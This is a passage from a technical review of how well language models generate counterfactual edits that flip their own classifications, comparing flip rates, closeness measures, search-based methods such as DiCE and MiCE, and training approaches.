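Averaged over the three prompts, the flip rate on reviews rises from 4% for the smallest Llama to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. On e-SNLI, it rises from 20% to 89% for Llama and from 51% to 94% for Qwen.

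Across all 60 cells, the Spearman correlation between model size and flip rate is 0.87. This statistic compares rankings, so it would be 1 if a larger model always had a higher flip rate. The researchers also fitted a regression that accounts for task, family and prompt, in which each doubling of size goes with a rise in flip rate of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 15). They present these figures as descriptive because the same tasks, families and prompts recur across the cells. The interval is probably too narrow, since only ten models are behind the 60 cells.

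The gain is also very uneven. Between 3 billion parameters and 7 or 8 billion, the baseline flip rate rises by 25 to 44 points for every family and task. Llama 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 8B, but does only 2.5 points better on reviews and 22 points better on e-SNLI. From Qwen 32B to Qwen 72B, the baseline flip rate rises from 92.0% to 94.0% on reviews, a difference of about four reviews, and falls from 94.7% to 93.7% on e-SNLI. If we average over the three prompts, the 32B model is slightly ahead on both tasks.

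So the gain of 12 points per doubling is an average over a steep stretch and a nearly flat one, and it can't be used to predict the flip rates of larger models. Adding 12 points to Qwen 72B's 94% on reviews would give a model twice its size a flip rate of 106%, which is impossible.

Much of the overall correlation depends on the small models. Recalculating it for only the six models with at least 7 billion parameters gives these values:

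| Task | Baseline | Chat history | Rationale-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| e-SNLI | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Six models are too few for any of these numbers to be precise. Size still seems to help on e-SNLI above 7 billion parameters, but whether it helps on reviews depends on the prompt. Some levelling off is unavoidable, since a model whose edits already flip its answer 94% of the time can't improve much. We therefore can't tell from the flip rate whether Qwen 72B locates its decision boundary more accurately than Qwen 32B.

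### Models that may give only one answer

With the baseline prompt, Llama 1B changed its answer on only about 6 of the 199 reviews, even though it altered about half of the text on average (a closeness of 0.50).

Its edits may have been bad, since a model this small can lose track of a long review or rewrite it without reversing the opinion. Or it may label nearly every review the same way. A model that always answers "positive" has a flip rate of zero however good its edits are, because no text will make it answer "negative".

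Kalyvas and colleagues don't report how accurately the models classified the texts or how often they gave each label, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If the second explanation holds for the smallest models, part of the size effect comes from their failure to do the original task at all, and is weak evidence of whether they can explain their answers.

Dropping every misclassified input, as Madsen and colleagues did, wouldn't solve this problem. A model that always answers "positive" is right about half the reviews in a balanced set. Those reviews would stay in the sample, and none of the model's edits to them would change its answer.

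Some evidence suggests that small models are worse at editing even when they classify well. In the experiment by Randl and colleagues, Gemma 2B classified review excerpts almost as well as Gemma 7B (F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.90), but its edits changed its answer only 39% of the time, compared with 95% for Gemma 7B. Gemma 2B could not have scored 0.89 by always giving the same label, so something else must explain the gap.

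But Gemma 2B always answered "negative" when the researchers masked every word of a review. Such a bias could make some edits fail, for example if a model tried to turn a negative review positive and produced something vague.

Label bias, a preference for certain answers regardless of the input, isn't limited to small models. *Beyond Performance* (2024) examined ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 classification tasks and found that the bias persisted as the models got larger. The study left out smaller models because they often perform poorly when prompted, so it doesn't cover the sizes with the lowest flip rates in the table.

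On e-SNLI, edits are also easier in one direction than the other. A model can stop a paragraph from implying a statement by changing almost any detail, such as a dog into a cat, but to make a paragraph imply a statement, it has to add everything the statement claims. A model that usually answers "yes" therefore gets the easier edits. This could be why Qwen 1.5B flipped 53% of its e-SNLI answers with the baseline prompt but only 17% of its answers on reviews, though the paper doesn't separate the two directions.

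The printed example for e-SNLI seems to have its two sentences in the wrong places, which raises a further doubt. The paragraph is "An animal is running outside", and the question is whether it implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. The model answers yes, but it should answer no, because the animal might not be a dog and there might be no ball. The implication holds the other way round. If the real test items had the same order, a model that answered the question as written would start from "no" in most cases and face the harder kind of edit. The example may only be a careless illustration, but the missing accuracy figures would have shown whether the test items had the same problem.

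To tell whether the small model writes bad edits or favors one answer when classifying, the researchers could give it the edits that a large model wrote for the same reviews. If its answers still didn't change, the problem would be in how it classifies.

### Why tables and text give different answers about size

The two experiments covered different ranges of model size. Four of the seven models that Mayne and colleagues tested have published sizes, from 27 to 70 billion parameters, and the other three sizes are undisclosed. Only three of the ten models in the text experiment are that large: Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. On reviews with the baseline prompt, Llama 70B had a lower flip rate than Qwen 32B, which is less than half its size. A test of only these three models would also have found no clear relationship with size.

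Other results on model size fit this explanation. In the experiment on six text datasets, where the trend was mixed, the smaller model in each pair had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is above the range where the flip rate rises most steeply here. In the tests by Madsen and colleagues, larger models had an advantage except in the case of Falcon, and Falcon 40B was also slightly worse than Falcon 7B at classifying the texts. Extra parameters seem to help when they make a model better at the task, as they usually do.

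Differences in model size can't explain all the results, because the large models did well on text and badly on tables. All the prompts in the text experiment asked for minimal changes, and the three largest models still flipped between 82% and 96% of their answers. In the tabular experiment, asking for the smallest change lowered the average flip rate to between 20% and 36%, depending on the task.

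This difference probably comes from how the size of an edit is measured. In a long review, a model can make a dozen swaps like "engaging" for "dull" and go well past its decision boundary while keeping nearly all of the text, so it can change its answer without locating the boundary. In a table of house sizes, a change large enough to be sure of crossing the boundary also counts as a large edit.

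An edit can have a high closeness even if it changes many more words than necessary. Suppose a 600-word review contains 20 critical words, and the model would change its verdict if 6 of them became favourable. Replacing 6 words gives a closeness of 0.99. Replacing all 20, more than three times as many as necessary, still gives about 0.97.

Excess distance would show whether the edits were larger than necessary, but closeness only measures how much of the original text survived. Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim that their edits are the smallest possible, but they write that the closeness scores support the minimality of the explanations. The scores support this only in the weak sense that the models didn't rewrite most of the text.

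Even in that sense, some scores aren't very high. Qwen 32B's average closeness on reviews was 0.74 with the baseline prompt, which would mean changing roughly 155 words of a 600-word review. Qwen 7B with chat history scored 0.49.

Their second measure, which compares meaning, doesn't solve the problem. It gives similarities between 0.94 and 0.98 for reviews edited by the three largest models, even though most of those edits turned a negative review into a positive one or the reverse. The measure seems to reflect mainly what a review is about, which stays the same, and hardly at all whether the reviewer liked the film.

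Edits can also stay close to the original text but fail to change the answer. On e-SNLI, Llama 3B with the rationale-guided prompt made the closest edits, with a closeness of 0.89, but only 25% of them changed its answer. The paper doesn't state whether the closeness averages include failed edits. If they do, a model that returned every text unchanged would get a perfect closeness score.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Larger models are much better at writing a text that they will classify differently, up to roughly 8 billion parameters and on some tasks beyond that. Neither experiment shows that size helps a model locate its boundary, because the text experiment couldn't measure this and the tabular one included no small models.

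### Naming the evidence before editing it

Kalyvas and colleagues write that the rationale-guided prompt lowers the flip rate while making edits closer to the original and to the human evidence. Of the three prompts, it had the highest closeness in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the highest ESMP in 15 as well.

The claim about the flip rate is only partly right. The rationale-guided prompt had a lower flip rate than chat history in 13 of the 20 combinations, but a higher one than the baseline prompt in 11. Its average over all 20 was also slightly higher than the baseline's, at 63% against 62%. The abstract's statement that the prompt "does not consistently improve faithfulness" is more accurate.

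The rationale-guided prompt affected models differently, which the averages don't show. It lowered the flip rate on both tasks for all three Qwen models with at least 14 billion parameters. The falls ranged from 7 to 11 points on reviews, but some on e-SNLI were tiny, such as 0.6 points for Qwen 14B. Llama 8B's flip rate on reviews rose from 80% to 94%.

The researchers suggest that the words a model lists may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision process. That could be true, but a simpler possible explanation for the six falls in flip rate is that the models picked the right words and changed too few of them. The prompt allows a model to change only words on its list, and only a minimal set of those. Closeness rose in all six cases. For Qwen 32B on reviews, it rose from 0.74 to 0.90 while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. This would be a mild form of the trade-off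 between validity and minimality in the tabular experiment.

In 6 of the 20 combinations, the rationale-guided prompt avoided the trade-off and produced edits that were both closer and more often valid than the baseline ones. On reviews, this happened with Llama 1B, 8B and 70B and with Qwen 7B. Llama 8B's closeness rose from 0.70 to 0.86 along with its flip rate, so its baseline edits had probably changed a lot of text that didn't affect the answer. Llama 1B's flip rate went up by only one review.

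### Editing for "the classifier"

The baseline prompt for reviews doesn't tell the model that it made the original classification, and refers to "the classifier" as though it were another system. The e-SNLI version doesn't mention a classifier when it asks for the edit. It says that the statement follows from the paragraph and asks for a paragraph from which the statement doesn't follow.

As in the earlier tests on reviews, a good editor could do what these prompts ask without any self-knowledge. Larger models are generally better at both editing and classifying, so the flip rate would rise with size even if no model knew anything about itself. Kalyvas and colleagues interpret the trend as showing that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. ESMP rises by about 3 points with each doubling in size, which is consistent with this interpretation, but it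 would also rise if larger models were just better at finding the words that people consider important.

Chat history comes closer to a test of self-explanation, because the model can see that it gave the first answer. The flip rate was higher than with the baseline prompt in 16 of the 20 combinations, though the average gain was less than 4 points. The biggest gain was Llama 8B's on reviews, from 80% to 97%, while Qwen 72B fell from 94% to 85%.

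The gain might come from the model drawing on its own earlier judgement. It might also come from seeing the permitted labels and the exact question that will be asked about the edited text, which are both in the earlier conversation and could help any competent editor. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have shown a model the same conversation with another model's answer in it, then checked which model's verdict the edit changed.

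## Edits found by search compared with edits the model proposes

Researchers had programs for finding counterfactuals long before they asked chat models to explain their own answers. Most of these programs are search-based generators, which try candidate edits on a classifier and keep those that change its answer. Because the program tests each edit, the classifier doesn't have to predict how its answer would change, whereas a model that proposes its own edit has to predict this without a test.

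Language models are bad at predicting which edits will change their own answers, but when the input is a small table, a search program can test a handful of edits instead. Search has less of an advantage on free text, where language models write more natural edits than most search programs and sometimes change more answers.

### Balancing the target against the distance

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into a single sum to be minimised:

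λ × (*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

Here *f* produces a number, such as a credit score, and *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The first term is the loss, which grows as the output for the edited input gets further from *y′*. The second is the distance between the edited input and the original. The weight λ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance.

The program starts with a low λ and uses gradient descent to look for the *x′* with the smallest sum. It works out how the sum would change if each feature moved slightly, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats. After each search, it raises λ and searches again, until the score is close enough to the target.

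Suppose the applicant who earns £30,000 and would get the loan at £45,000 has a score of 0.2 and needs 0.5, and her score rises by 0.02 for every extra £1,000 she earns. (The scores are invented.) If each extra £1,000 also adds 0.01 to the distance, the sum is smallest when her income rises by 15 − 12.5/λ thousand pounds. That is £2,500 when λ is 1, £13,750 when λ is 10 and £14,875 when λ is 100.

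With a low λ, the program therefore fails in the same way as a language model given the minimal prompt, by proposing a small edit that doesn't reach the boundary. But it receives the score after each round and can correct the edit. Since even £14,875 falls slightly short, it also has to accept a result just short of the threshold or aim just past it.

A search can also run out of steps. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) treats a search as finished when the probability of the target class passes a threshold or when the program has used all its steps. In the second case the edit may not work, but the program can detect this.

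DiCE, a method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, searches for several edits at once to give a loan applicant a choice, for example between earning more and borrowing less. It minimizes the sum of a loss and a distance from the original for every edit, minus a reward for diversity. For two edits at a distance *d* from each other, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is 0 if the edits are identical and 0.56 if *d* is 0.5. The reward pushes the edits apart, so they can't all be as close to the original as possible. DiCE then removes unneeded changes by restoring features to their original values one at a time for as long as the answer stays flipped.

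### Searching through words

Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, but a small step from "dull" towards "gripping" does not produce a recognisable word. Programs that edit text therefore have to choose among whole words.

HotFlip, designed to attack classifiers, searches for edits in the most direct way. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024), it uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement would change the output. It then combines replacements by beam search, keeping a fixed number of the most promising versions at each step, and stops when the answer flips. CLOSS works similarly, but a language model first narrows the options to words that fit the sentence.

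Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, replaced whole groups of words. MiCE uses an editor, a language model called T5, which they trained by hiding words in labelled texts and having it fill the gaps. Because the editor sees the label, it learns to choose words that suit it. To explain a new decision, the program goes through these steps:

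1. Rank the words by their influence on the classifier's answer, using its gradients.
2. Mask a share of the most influential words.
3. Give the editor the masked text with the opposite label, and collect several ways of filling the gaps.
4. Test each version on the classifier.
5. If one flips the answer, mask fewer words. If none does, mask more.

The last step is a binary search over the share of words to mask. If masking 40% works and 20% doesn't, the program tries 30%, and so on. A beam search keeps the best versions for further editing (*Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, 2022). The resulting edit is small but not guaranteed to be the smallest. A shorter edit might change words that the ranking placed low, or use words the editor never suggested.

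In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on pairs of original and edited sentences. The user can ask for one of eight kinds of edit, including negation, inserting or deleting a phrase, and shuffling (*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, 2023). The classifier plays no part in writing the edits, so to explain a decision, the user has to run the finished sentences through the classifier and keep those that change its answer most. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) questions whether this explains the classifier, since the classifier is used only to filter the sentences.

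Unfiltered Polyjuice edits, like self-proposed ones, are written by a language model and not tested to see whether they change the answer. However, the model that writes a Polyjuice edit is not the one that gave the answer.

### What a search costs on the house prices

The house prices task from the tabular experiment has 1,600 possible inputs. A program can query the model on each one and pick the input closest to the original that gets the other answer. This takes at most 1,600 queries, and the resulting edit is valid and minimal by construction if the model answers consistently.

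The 1,600 answers needed to explain one house also give the closest valid edit for every other house in the table. Explaining every house therefore takes one short answer per house, which is less work for the model than writing 1,600 proposals.

For a single house, the program needs fewer queries if it starts with the smallest edits and stops at the first that works. The house in the earlier invented case has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors, and its closest valid edit is a cut to 7,000 square feet. The program would test edits in order of Gower's distance, starting with 9,500, 9,000, 8,500 and 8,000 square feet, then four bedrooms at the full area, then 7,500 square feet, then four bedrooms with 9,500 square feet, and then 7,000 square feet. It would find the minimal edit on its eighth query. The number of queries grows quickly if the boundary is farther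 away, but the result is always minimal because the program has already ruled out every closer edit.

Bisection needs even fewer queries. The program changes only the area, tests the middle of the remaining range, and discards the half that can't contain the boundary. For the same house, it would test 5,000 square feet (below $1,500,000), 7,500 (above), 6,000 (below), 6,500 (below) and 7,000 (below), so 7,000 is the largest area that gets the lower price. With 20 possible areas, five queries are always enough.

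Bisection works only if the answer changes once along the line. If the model oddly put houses of 9,000 square feet below the threshold and those of 8,000 above it, bisection could miss the closer edit. Bisecting on area also ignores the other features. If removing one bedroom were enough to lower the price, that edit would have a distance of 0.063, compared with 0.079 for the cut in area. The program could cover the rooms as well by running a bisection for each of the 80 combinations of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This would take at most 400 queries in total, and the answer would still have to change only once along each line.

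Mayne and colleagues gave R1 70B a six-step prompt that describes nearly the same procedure, except that the model predicts each answer instead of getting it. Its edits to houses worked 23% of the time. With five real answers, it could have found the exact change in area for any house where changing the area alone is enough to change the answer and the answer changes only once.

There is no such guarantee for free text. In a 20-word sentence with 30 candidate replacements per word, there are 600 ways to replace one word and 171,000 ways to replace two. McAleese and Keane used 30 candidates per position in their tests of HotFlip and kept 15 versions at each step, so the program did not test most combinations.

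### Language models editing for other classifiers

Several researchers have compared language models with older methods of generating edits, but in most cases the language model was explaining a different classifier's decisions. Those experiments show how good language models are at writing edits, but they don't test how well the models explain their own decisions.

McAleese and Keane used BERT, an older language model with 110 million parameters, as the classifier. They took 1,000 examples each from SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, and QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the edits for two of the five methods. One used a naive prompt, which was a direct request for a minimal edit, and the other used a guided prompt, which was a rationale-guided request.

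Similarity in the table is one minus the normalised edit distance. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under GPT-2, so lower values mean more natural writing.

| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
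| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

On film reviews, GPT-4 Turbo came fairly close to CLOSS, and its edits read more naturally. On QNLI, CLOSS flipped more than twice as many answers as GPT-4 Turbo, and its edits were smaller. McAleese and Keane suggest that on this task it is hard to tell which words matter to the classifier without its gradients. That may be right, but CLOSS could also try many combinations before choosing one, while GPT-4 Turbo had a single attempt. The experiment can't show how much of CLOSS's advantage came from the gradients and how much from the extra attempts.

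Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, who devised the two prompts, got results that look better for language models in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024). Their classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the prompts explicitly mention "a trained black-box classifier". They tested seven language models on IMDB reviews, news articles with four possible topics, and SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

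BAE, one of the older methods, is an attack program that masks words and uses BERT to suggest replacements. Each cell gives the flip rate in per cent, then the average edit distance over the whole test set, including failed edits.

| Method | IMDB | News topics | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 80 / 0.04 | 25 / 0.06 | 74 / 0.05 |
| GPT-4, guided | 97 / 0.14 | 82 / 0.23 | 74 / 0.15 |
| GPT-4, naive | 100 / 0.23 | 84 / 0.28 | 78 / 0.15 |
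| GPT-4o, guided | 94 / 0.39 | 63 / 0.19 | 67 / 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, naive | 100 / 0.56 | 90 / 0.55 | 79 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, guided | 91 / 0.45 | 47 / 0.20 | 45 / 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, naive | 97 / 0.52 | 75 / 0.51 | 62 / 0.47 |

GPT-4 flipped far more news labels than BAE. This is partly because BAE, an attack program, is designed to preserve a text's meaning, and it is hard to change an article's label from sport to business without changing what the article is about. On SNLI, BAE did about as well as GPT-4 with edits a third of the size.

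Polyjuice flipped 97% of the IMDB labels here, compared with 35% of the SST-2 labels in the other experiment. Its IMDB edits had an average distance of 0.88, so it was largely writing new reviews rather than editing the originals.

The guided prompt produced edits closer to the original than the naive prompt did in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, but its flip rate was lower in 17 of them. The same trade-off between validity and minimality therefore appears when models are not explaining themselves. It seems to arise whenever a language model has to guess where a boundary lies, whether its own or another classifier's.

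If models had useful knowledge of their own boundaries, they should be better at changing their own labels than another model's. Llama 3 8B allows a rough comparison, because Kalyvas and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on its own labels, with very similar prompts. With the direct request, the model flipped DistilBERT's label on 97% of reviews and its own on 80%, but the edits for DistilBERT were much larger (a distance of 0.52, compared with 0.30). With the guided request, it flipped DistilBERT's label 91% of the time at a distance of 0.45, and its own 94% of the time at a distance of 0.14.

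Self-knowledge could explain the second result, but the later experiment may also have used a newer release that follows instructions better, or reviews whose classification is easier to flip. To separate these explanations, the same model would have to edit the same reviews for both classifiers.

Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) compared several common language models on three tasks in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*. Mayne and colleagues group this work with Polyjuice as an example of using a separate language model to produce candidate edits, so it doesn't test self-explanation either. Nguyen's team also judged the edits by how much they helped as training data for other models. This purpose differs from explaining a decision, and it affects which label an edit has to change.

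### Retries and feedback

A language model can also take part in a search. It writes an edit, a program tests the edit on the classifier, and if the classifier's answer hasn't changed, the model tries again. Randl and colleagues used a simple version of this in *Mind the Gap*. The edits were meant to change the model's own answers, and the model received no comments on failed edits.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) again used BERT as the classifier but added feedback to each retry. Depending on the version, the feedback was BERT's confidence in its answer, the words that had influenced BERT most (according to SHAP or one of three similar techniques), or the language model's own comments on its failed edit. The program stopped when an edit worked or the retries ran out.

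They compared this with three existing methods, including the naive prompt from Bhattacharjee's experiment and Causal What-Ifs, in which the model revises its edits by reflecting on them, without outside feedback. Across all models and tasks, they report a flip rate 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of the existing methods, with 4.95% lower similarity in meaning.

The paper also reports results for retries without feedback and for feedback that named randomly chosen words. These are the flip rates in per cent for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On SNLI, the model edited either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis).

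| Method | IMDB | News topics | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prompt, one attempt | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 89.0 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| Retries without feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Retries, random words named | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| Retries, SHAP words named | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| Retries, BERT's confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 |
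| Retries, written comments | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt occurred without any feedback. Some of it may come from differences in the prompts, but much of it probably comes from testing and retrying.

Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally helps, and on average it does, but its content seems to matter less than having some. Retries that named random words averaged 80.0% over the four columns, higher than retries with any real feedback except BERT's confidence (80.9%). Retries without feedback averaged 74.8%, as did retries that named the words chosen by LIME, another technique for finding influential words. Perhaps any new instruction stops the model from repeating the same failed edit, and random words do this as well as accurate ones.

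Giving a model the influential words also has mixed results when it makes only one attempt. *FitCF* (2025) warns that the words a language model names as important may be wrong, and takes them from the classifier instead. CGG, the third existing method in the *iFlip* comparison, also takes them from the classifier. With OLMo 2, CGG flipped 89% of IMDB labels, compared with 59% for the naive prompt, but on SNLI premises it flipped only 17%, compared with 31%. With Llama 3.3 70B, its advantage on IMDB disappeared. These results fit Randl and colleagues' finding on food recalls that models often located the right word but replaced it with something that left the label unchanged.

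When the researchers let the model continue after its first successful edit, it sometimes revised that edit into one that failed, so the flip rate fell. They take this as evidence that refining a valid edit further doesn't help in practice. But the drop seems to have happened because the program didn't keep the last version that worked. DiCE undoes changes only while the answer stays flipped, so it can shrink an edit and keep it valid.

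### Whose answer has to change

The programs described so far check an edit with the classifier they are explaining. That check is right for an explanation but not for every use of counterfactuals. Some researchers want edited texts with new labels as extra training data, and for that the correct label must have changed.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, studied which model should judge edits for that second purpose. Five language models wrote the edits, 15 models judged them, and 90 people labelled a sample. Judges from a different model family than the writer, with no special training on the dataset, agreed best with people. They were the closest match about twice as often as the worst. Judges trained on the dataset were more often the worst match than the closest, even though they were generally the most accurate classifiers. Even the best judges differed from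 people by 22.78 percentage points on average.

The results for Qwen 2.5 7B show how far apart the two standards can be. With Bhattacharjee's method, people agreed that 62% of its edits to film reviews had the new label, but when the model judged its own edits, it counted about 86% as flipped. On SNLI, people accepted 100% of the sampled edits and the model only about 56%. (The paper describes its differences as the judge's rate minus the people's rate, but that would put some judges above 100%, so the subtraction must run the other way.)

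A self-generated counterfactual only has to change the model's own answer, so these disagreements don't make the edits bad explanations. Using an independent judge would test whether the model understands the task as people do, which could hide the peculiarities that an explanation should reveal.

### When the smallest edit is a strange one

A common objection to minimality is that the smallest edit that flips an answer may be a bad explanation. Attack programs search for changes that a person would hardly notice. One of them, BAE, flipped 80% of DistilBERT's answers on IMDB reviews while changing about 4% of the text, and an automatic measure rated the edited reviews almost identical in meaning to the originals (0.99 out of 1). Such an edit may reveal a weakness in the classifier, but a user would learn little from an odd synonym about why the classifier labeled a review negative.

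People also don't seem to explain things with minimal edits. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney et al., 2022) compared counterfactuals that people and programs made for images a classifier had mislabelled. People made larger, more meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical example of the other class.

By this standard, some of the overshooting in the tabular experiment looks less like a mistake. When o3 turned a cheap house into the largest one in the table, it produced an extreme but recognisable example of an expensive house, which is a reasonable reply if the user wants to learn the model's concept of an expensive house.

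One answer to the objection is to measure size and plausibility separately. McAleese and Keane give validity, sparsity (how little changes) and plausibility separate scores. *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (2024) likewise lists three separate conditions: the class changes, the wording changes minimally, and the text is feasible and respects common sense. A tester can then look for the closest valid edit among the plausible ones. For example, the tester could remove the 17-year-olds with doctorates from the income table and recalculate every minimal edit. Some of the closest valid edits would then be farther from the original, so some proposals would have a smaller excess distance.

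Plausibility is harder to measure than size. Predictable writing has low perplexity, so a bland sentence unrelated to the original can score well. Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity on SST-2 but also the lowest flip rate and similarity. Ratings by people are better evidence but cost more. In the *iFlip* study, three people rated the feasibility of edits to ten news articles on a six-point scale. Edits made with written comments averaged 4.8, compared with 3.4 for the naive prompt. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

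The objection also doesn't apply to most of the failures that Mayne and colleagues found. With the minimal prompt, the models' edits usually didn't flip the answer, and an edit that doesn't work is a bad counterfactual however natural it looks. With the unconstrained prompt, the closest valid edits were often just as ordinary as the models' proposals. A house of 7,000 square feet, for example, isn't strange, and that edit is more useful than a typical cheap house to a user who needs to know how much of a change would have been enough.

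### A comparison with equal queries

Nobody appears to have compared self-proposed edits with searched ones on the same model while allowing both the same number of queries. McAleese and Keane, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, and the *iFlip* study used a language model to propose edits that would change the answers of another model, BERT or DistilBERT. Mayne and colleagues compared each model's proposals with the closest valid edits for that same model, but they found the closest edits from a complete record of its answers, while the model had one attempt per house and couldn't test it. *Mind the Gap* tested the model's candidate edits on the model itself, but its reported speed comparison was with SHAP, which doesn't produce edits.

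We therefore can't tell from the existing results how many queries a search would need to match a model's proposals. On house prices, o3 found the closest valid edit 24% of the time without using any queries to test edits. In the earlier invented example, where only the area affects the price, bisection would find it every time with five queries. A search limited to one or two queries would do much worse, and o3 might well beat it.

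The house prices task would allow a fair comparison of the two methods. Each method would get the same number of test answers per house, say one, two, five and ten, and the researchers would record the flip rate and excess distance at each limit. The model would see the result of each test before proposing its next edit. A third method could combine the two by asking the model for an unconstrained edit, which nearly always works, and then using the tests to shrink it. If the model cut the area from 10,000 to 2,000 square feet and changed nothing else, four more tests would find the smallest cut that works, again assuming the answer changes only once.

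A comparison should report how much text each method makes the model produce, as well as the number of queries. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it proposes an edit, while a test on the house prices task needs only a one-word answer. A few tests may therefore require less text than one carefully reasoned proposal.

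## Training models to propose edits that work

If models predict their own answers badly because ordinary training never rewards it, as Mayne and colleagues suggest, training that does reward it should lead to better edits. Researchers have since trained models on several related skills, which are easy to confuse:

- **Judging an edit.** The model is told that a house shrinks from 10,000 to 7,000 square feet and says whether its answer would change.
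- **Proposing a valid edit.** The model names a house for which its answer would change.
- **Proposing the smallest valid edit.** The model names 7,000 square feet if its answer would still be the same at 7,500.

A model can propose edits that change its answer without being good at predicting which edits will, because it can always propose an extreme one. To find the smallest edit that works reliably, it has to know which edits would fail. A model that predicts this well could find the smallest one by checking edits in order of size, as a search program does.

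### Building examples from the model's own behaviour

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama 2, to propose edits. The tasks were to label tweets as positive or negative (Sentiment140), judge whether one sentence implies another (SNLI), and sort news headlines into four topics (AGNews).

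An edit that flips one model's answer may not flip another's, so the researchers could not use a standard set of correct edits. They built the examples from each model's own answers instead:

1. The model labels a text.
2. The researchers hide each word in turn and measure how much the probability of that label falls.
3. They take the word with the largest fall and ask the model for a replacement that would make its second most likely label very likely.

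The influence of a word *w* on the label *ŷ* is *p(ŷ | x)* − *p(ŷ | x without w)*. The paper's example is "I hate waking up early". Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.40 without "hate" and to 0.88 without "early" (these numbers are invented). "Hate" then has an influence of 0.50 and "early" has an influence of 0.02, so the model replaces "hate", and the training example becomes "I love waking up early".

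Many of these constructed edits don't work. On 1,000 tweets, they flipped the 7B model's answers 33% of the time and the 13B model's 44% of the time. The untrained models' own edits did worse (19% and 34%), but most of the training examples for tweets still contained an edit that had failed. The researchers could have tested each edit and kept only the ones that worked.

The models were trained on 50,000 constructed examples per task, mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's original training to preserve the models' ability to follow other instructions.

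### Why a limit of one word helps

If a trained model's edits change its answer more often than an untrained model's do, the trained model may have learned which words matter, or only to rewrite more of the text.

Doi and colleagues removed this ambiguity by asking for an edit of exactly one word and discarding any that changed more. Every edit they counted was the same size, so differences in flip rate can't come from differences in size. A valid one-word edit is also minimal if we measure distance in words, because the only smaller edit is to change nothing.

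Under the one-word limit, some texts may have no valid edit. A tweet with three separate complaints, for example, might stay negative whichever word the model changes. We don't know how many test inputs have this problem, so we can't tell how close any flip rate is to the best possible one. A rough estimate would be feasible, because the tweets average 13 words and trying 30 replacements for each word would take about 390 short classifications per tweet.

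### What the training changed

The researchers tested the models on about 5,000 new inputs per task. The models proposed edits in the same conversation as their first answer. The researchers then tested the edited inputs in a fresh context and counted any change of answer as a success. They also trained a control version of each model on the correct labels for the task, without any edits.

The first three columns of numbers are flip rates in per cent. The fourth shows how many edits met the conditions before and after training on edits. The last gives the number of valid one-word edits per 100 requests, calculated by multiplying these figures.

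| Model and task | Untrained | Trained on labels | Trained on edits | Usable edits | Valid edits per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tweets | 17.3 | 12.9 | 24.1 | 529 → 4,215 | 2 → 20 |
| 7B, SNLI | 7.6 | 7.9 | 17.0 | 659 → 4,834 | 1 → 16 |
| 7B, headlines | 8.7 | 3.5 | 24.9 | 691 → 4,895 | 1 → 24 |
| 13B, tweets | 30.3 | 27.0 | 59.5 | 1,072 → 4,516 | 7 → 54 |
| 13B, SNLI | 24.3 | 21.6 | 19.2 | 536 → 4,874 | 3 → 19 |
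| 13B, headlines | 4.9 | 2.7 | 41.7 | 1,094 → 4,867 | 1 → 41 |

The flip rate rose in five of the six cases. For the 13B model, it nearly doubled on tweets and rose more than eightfold on headlines, but it fell on SNLI.

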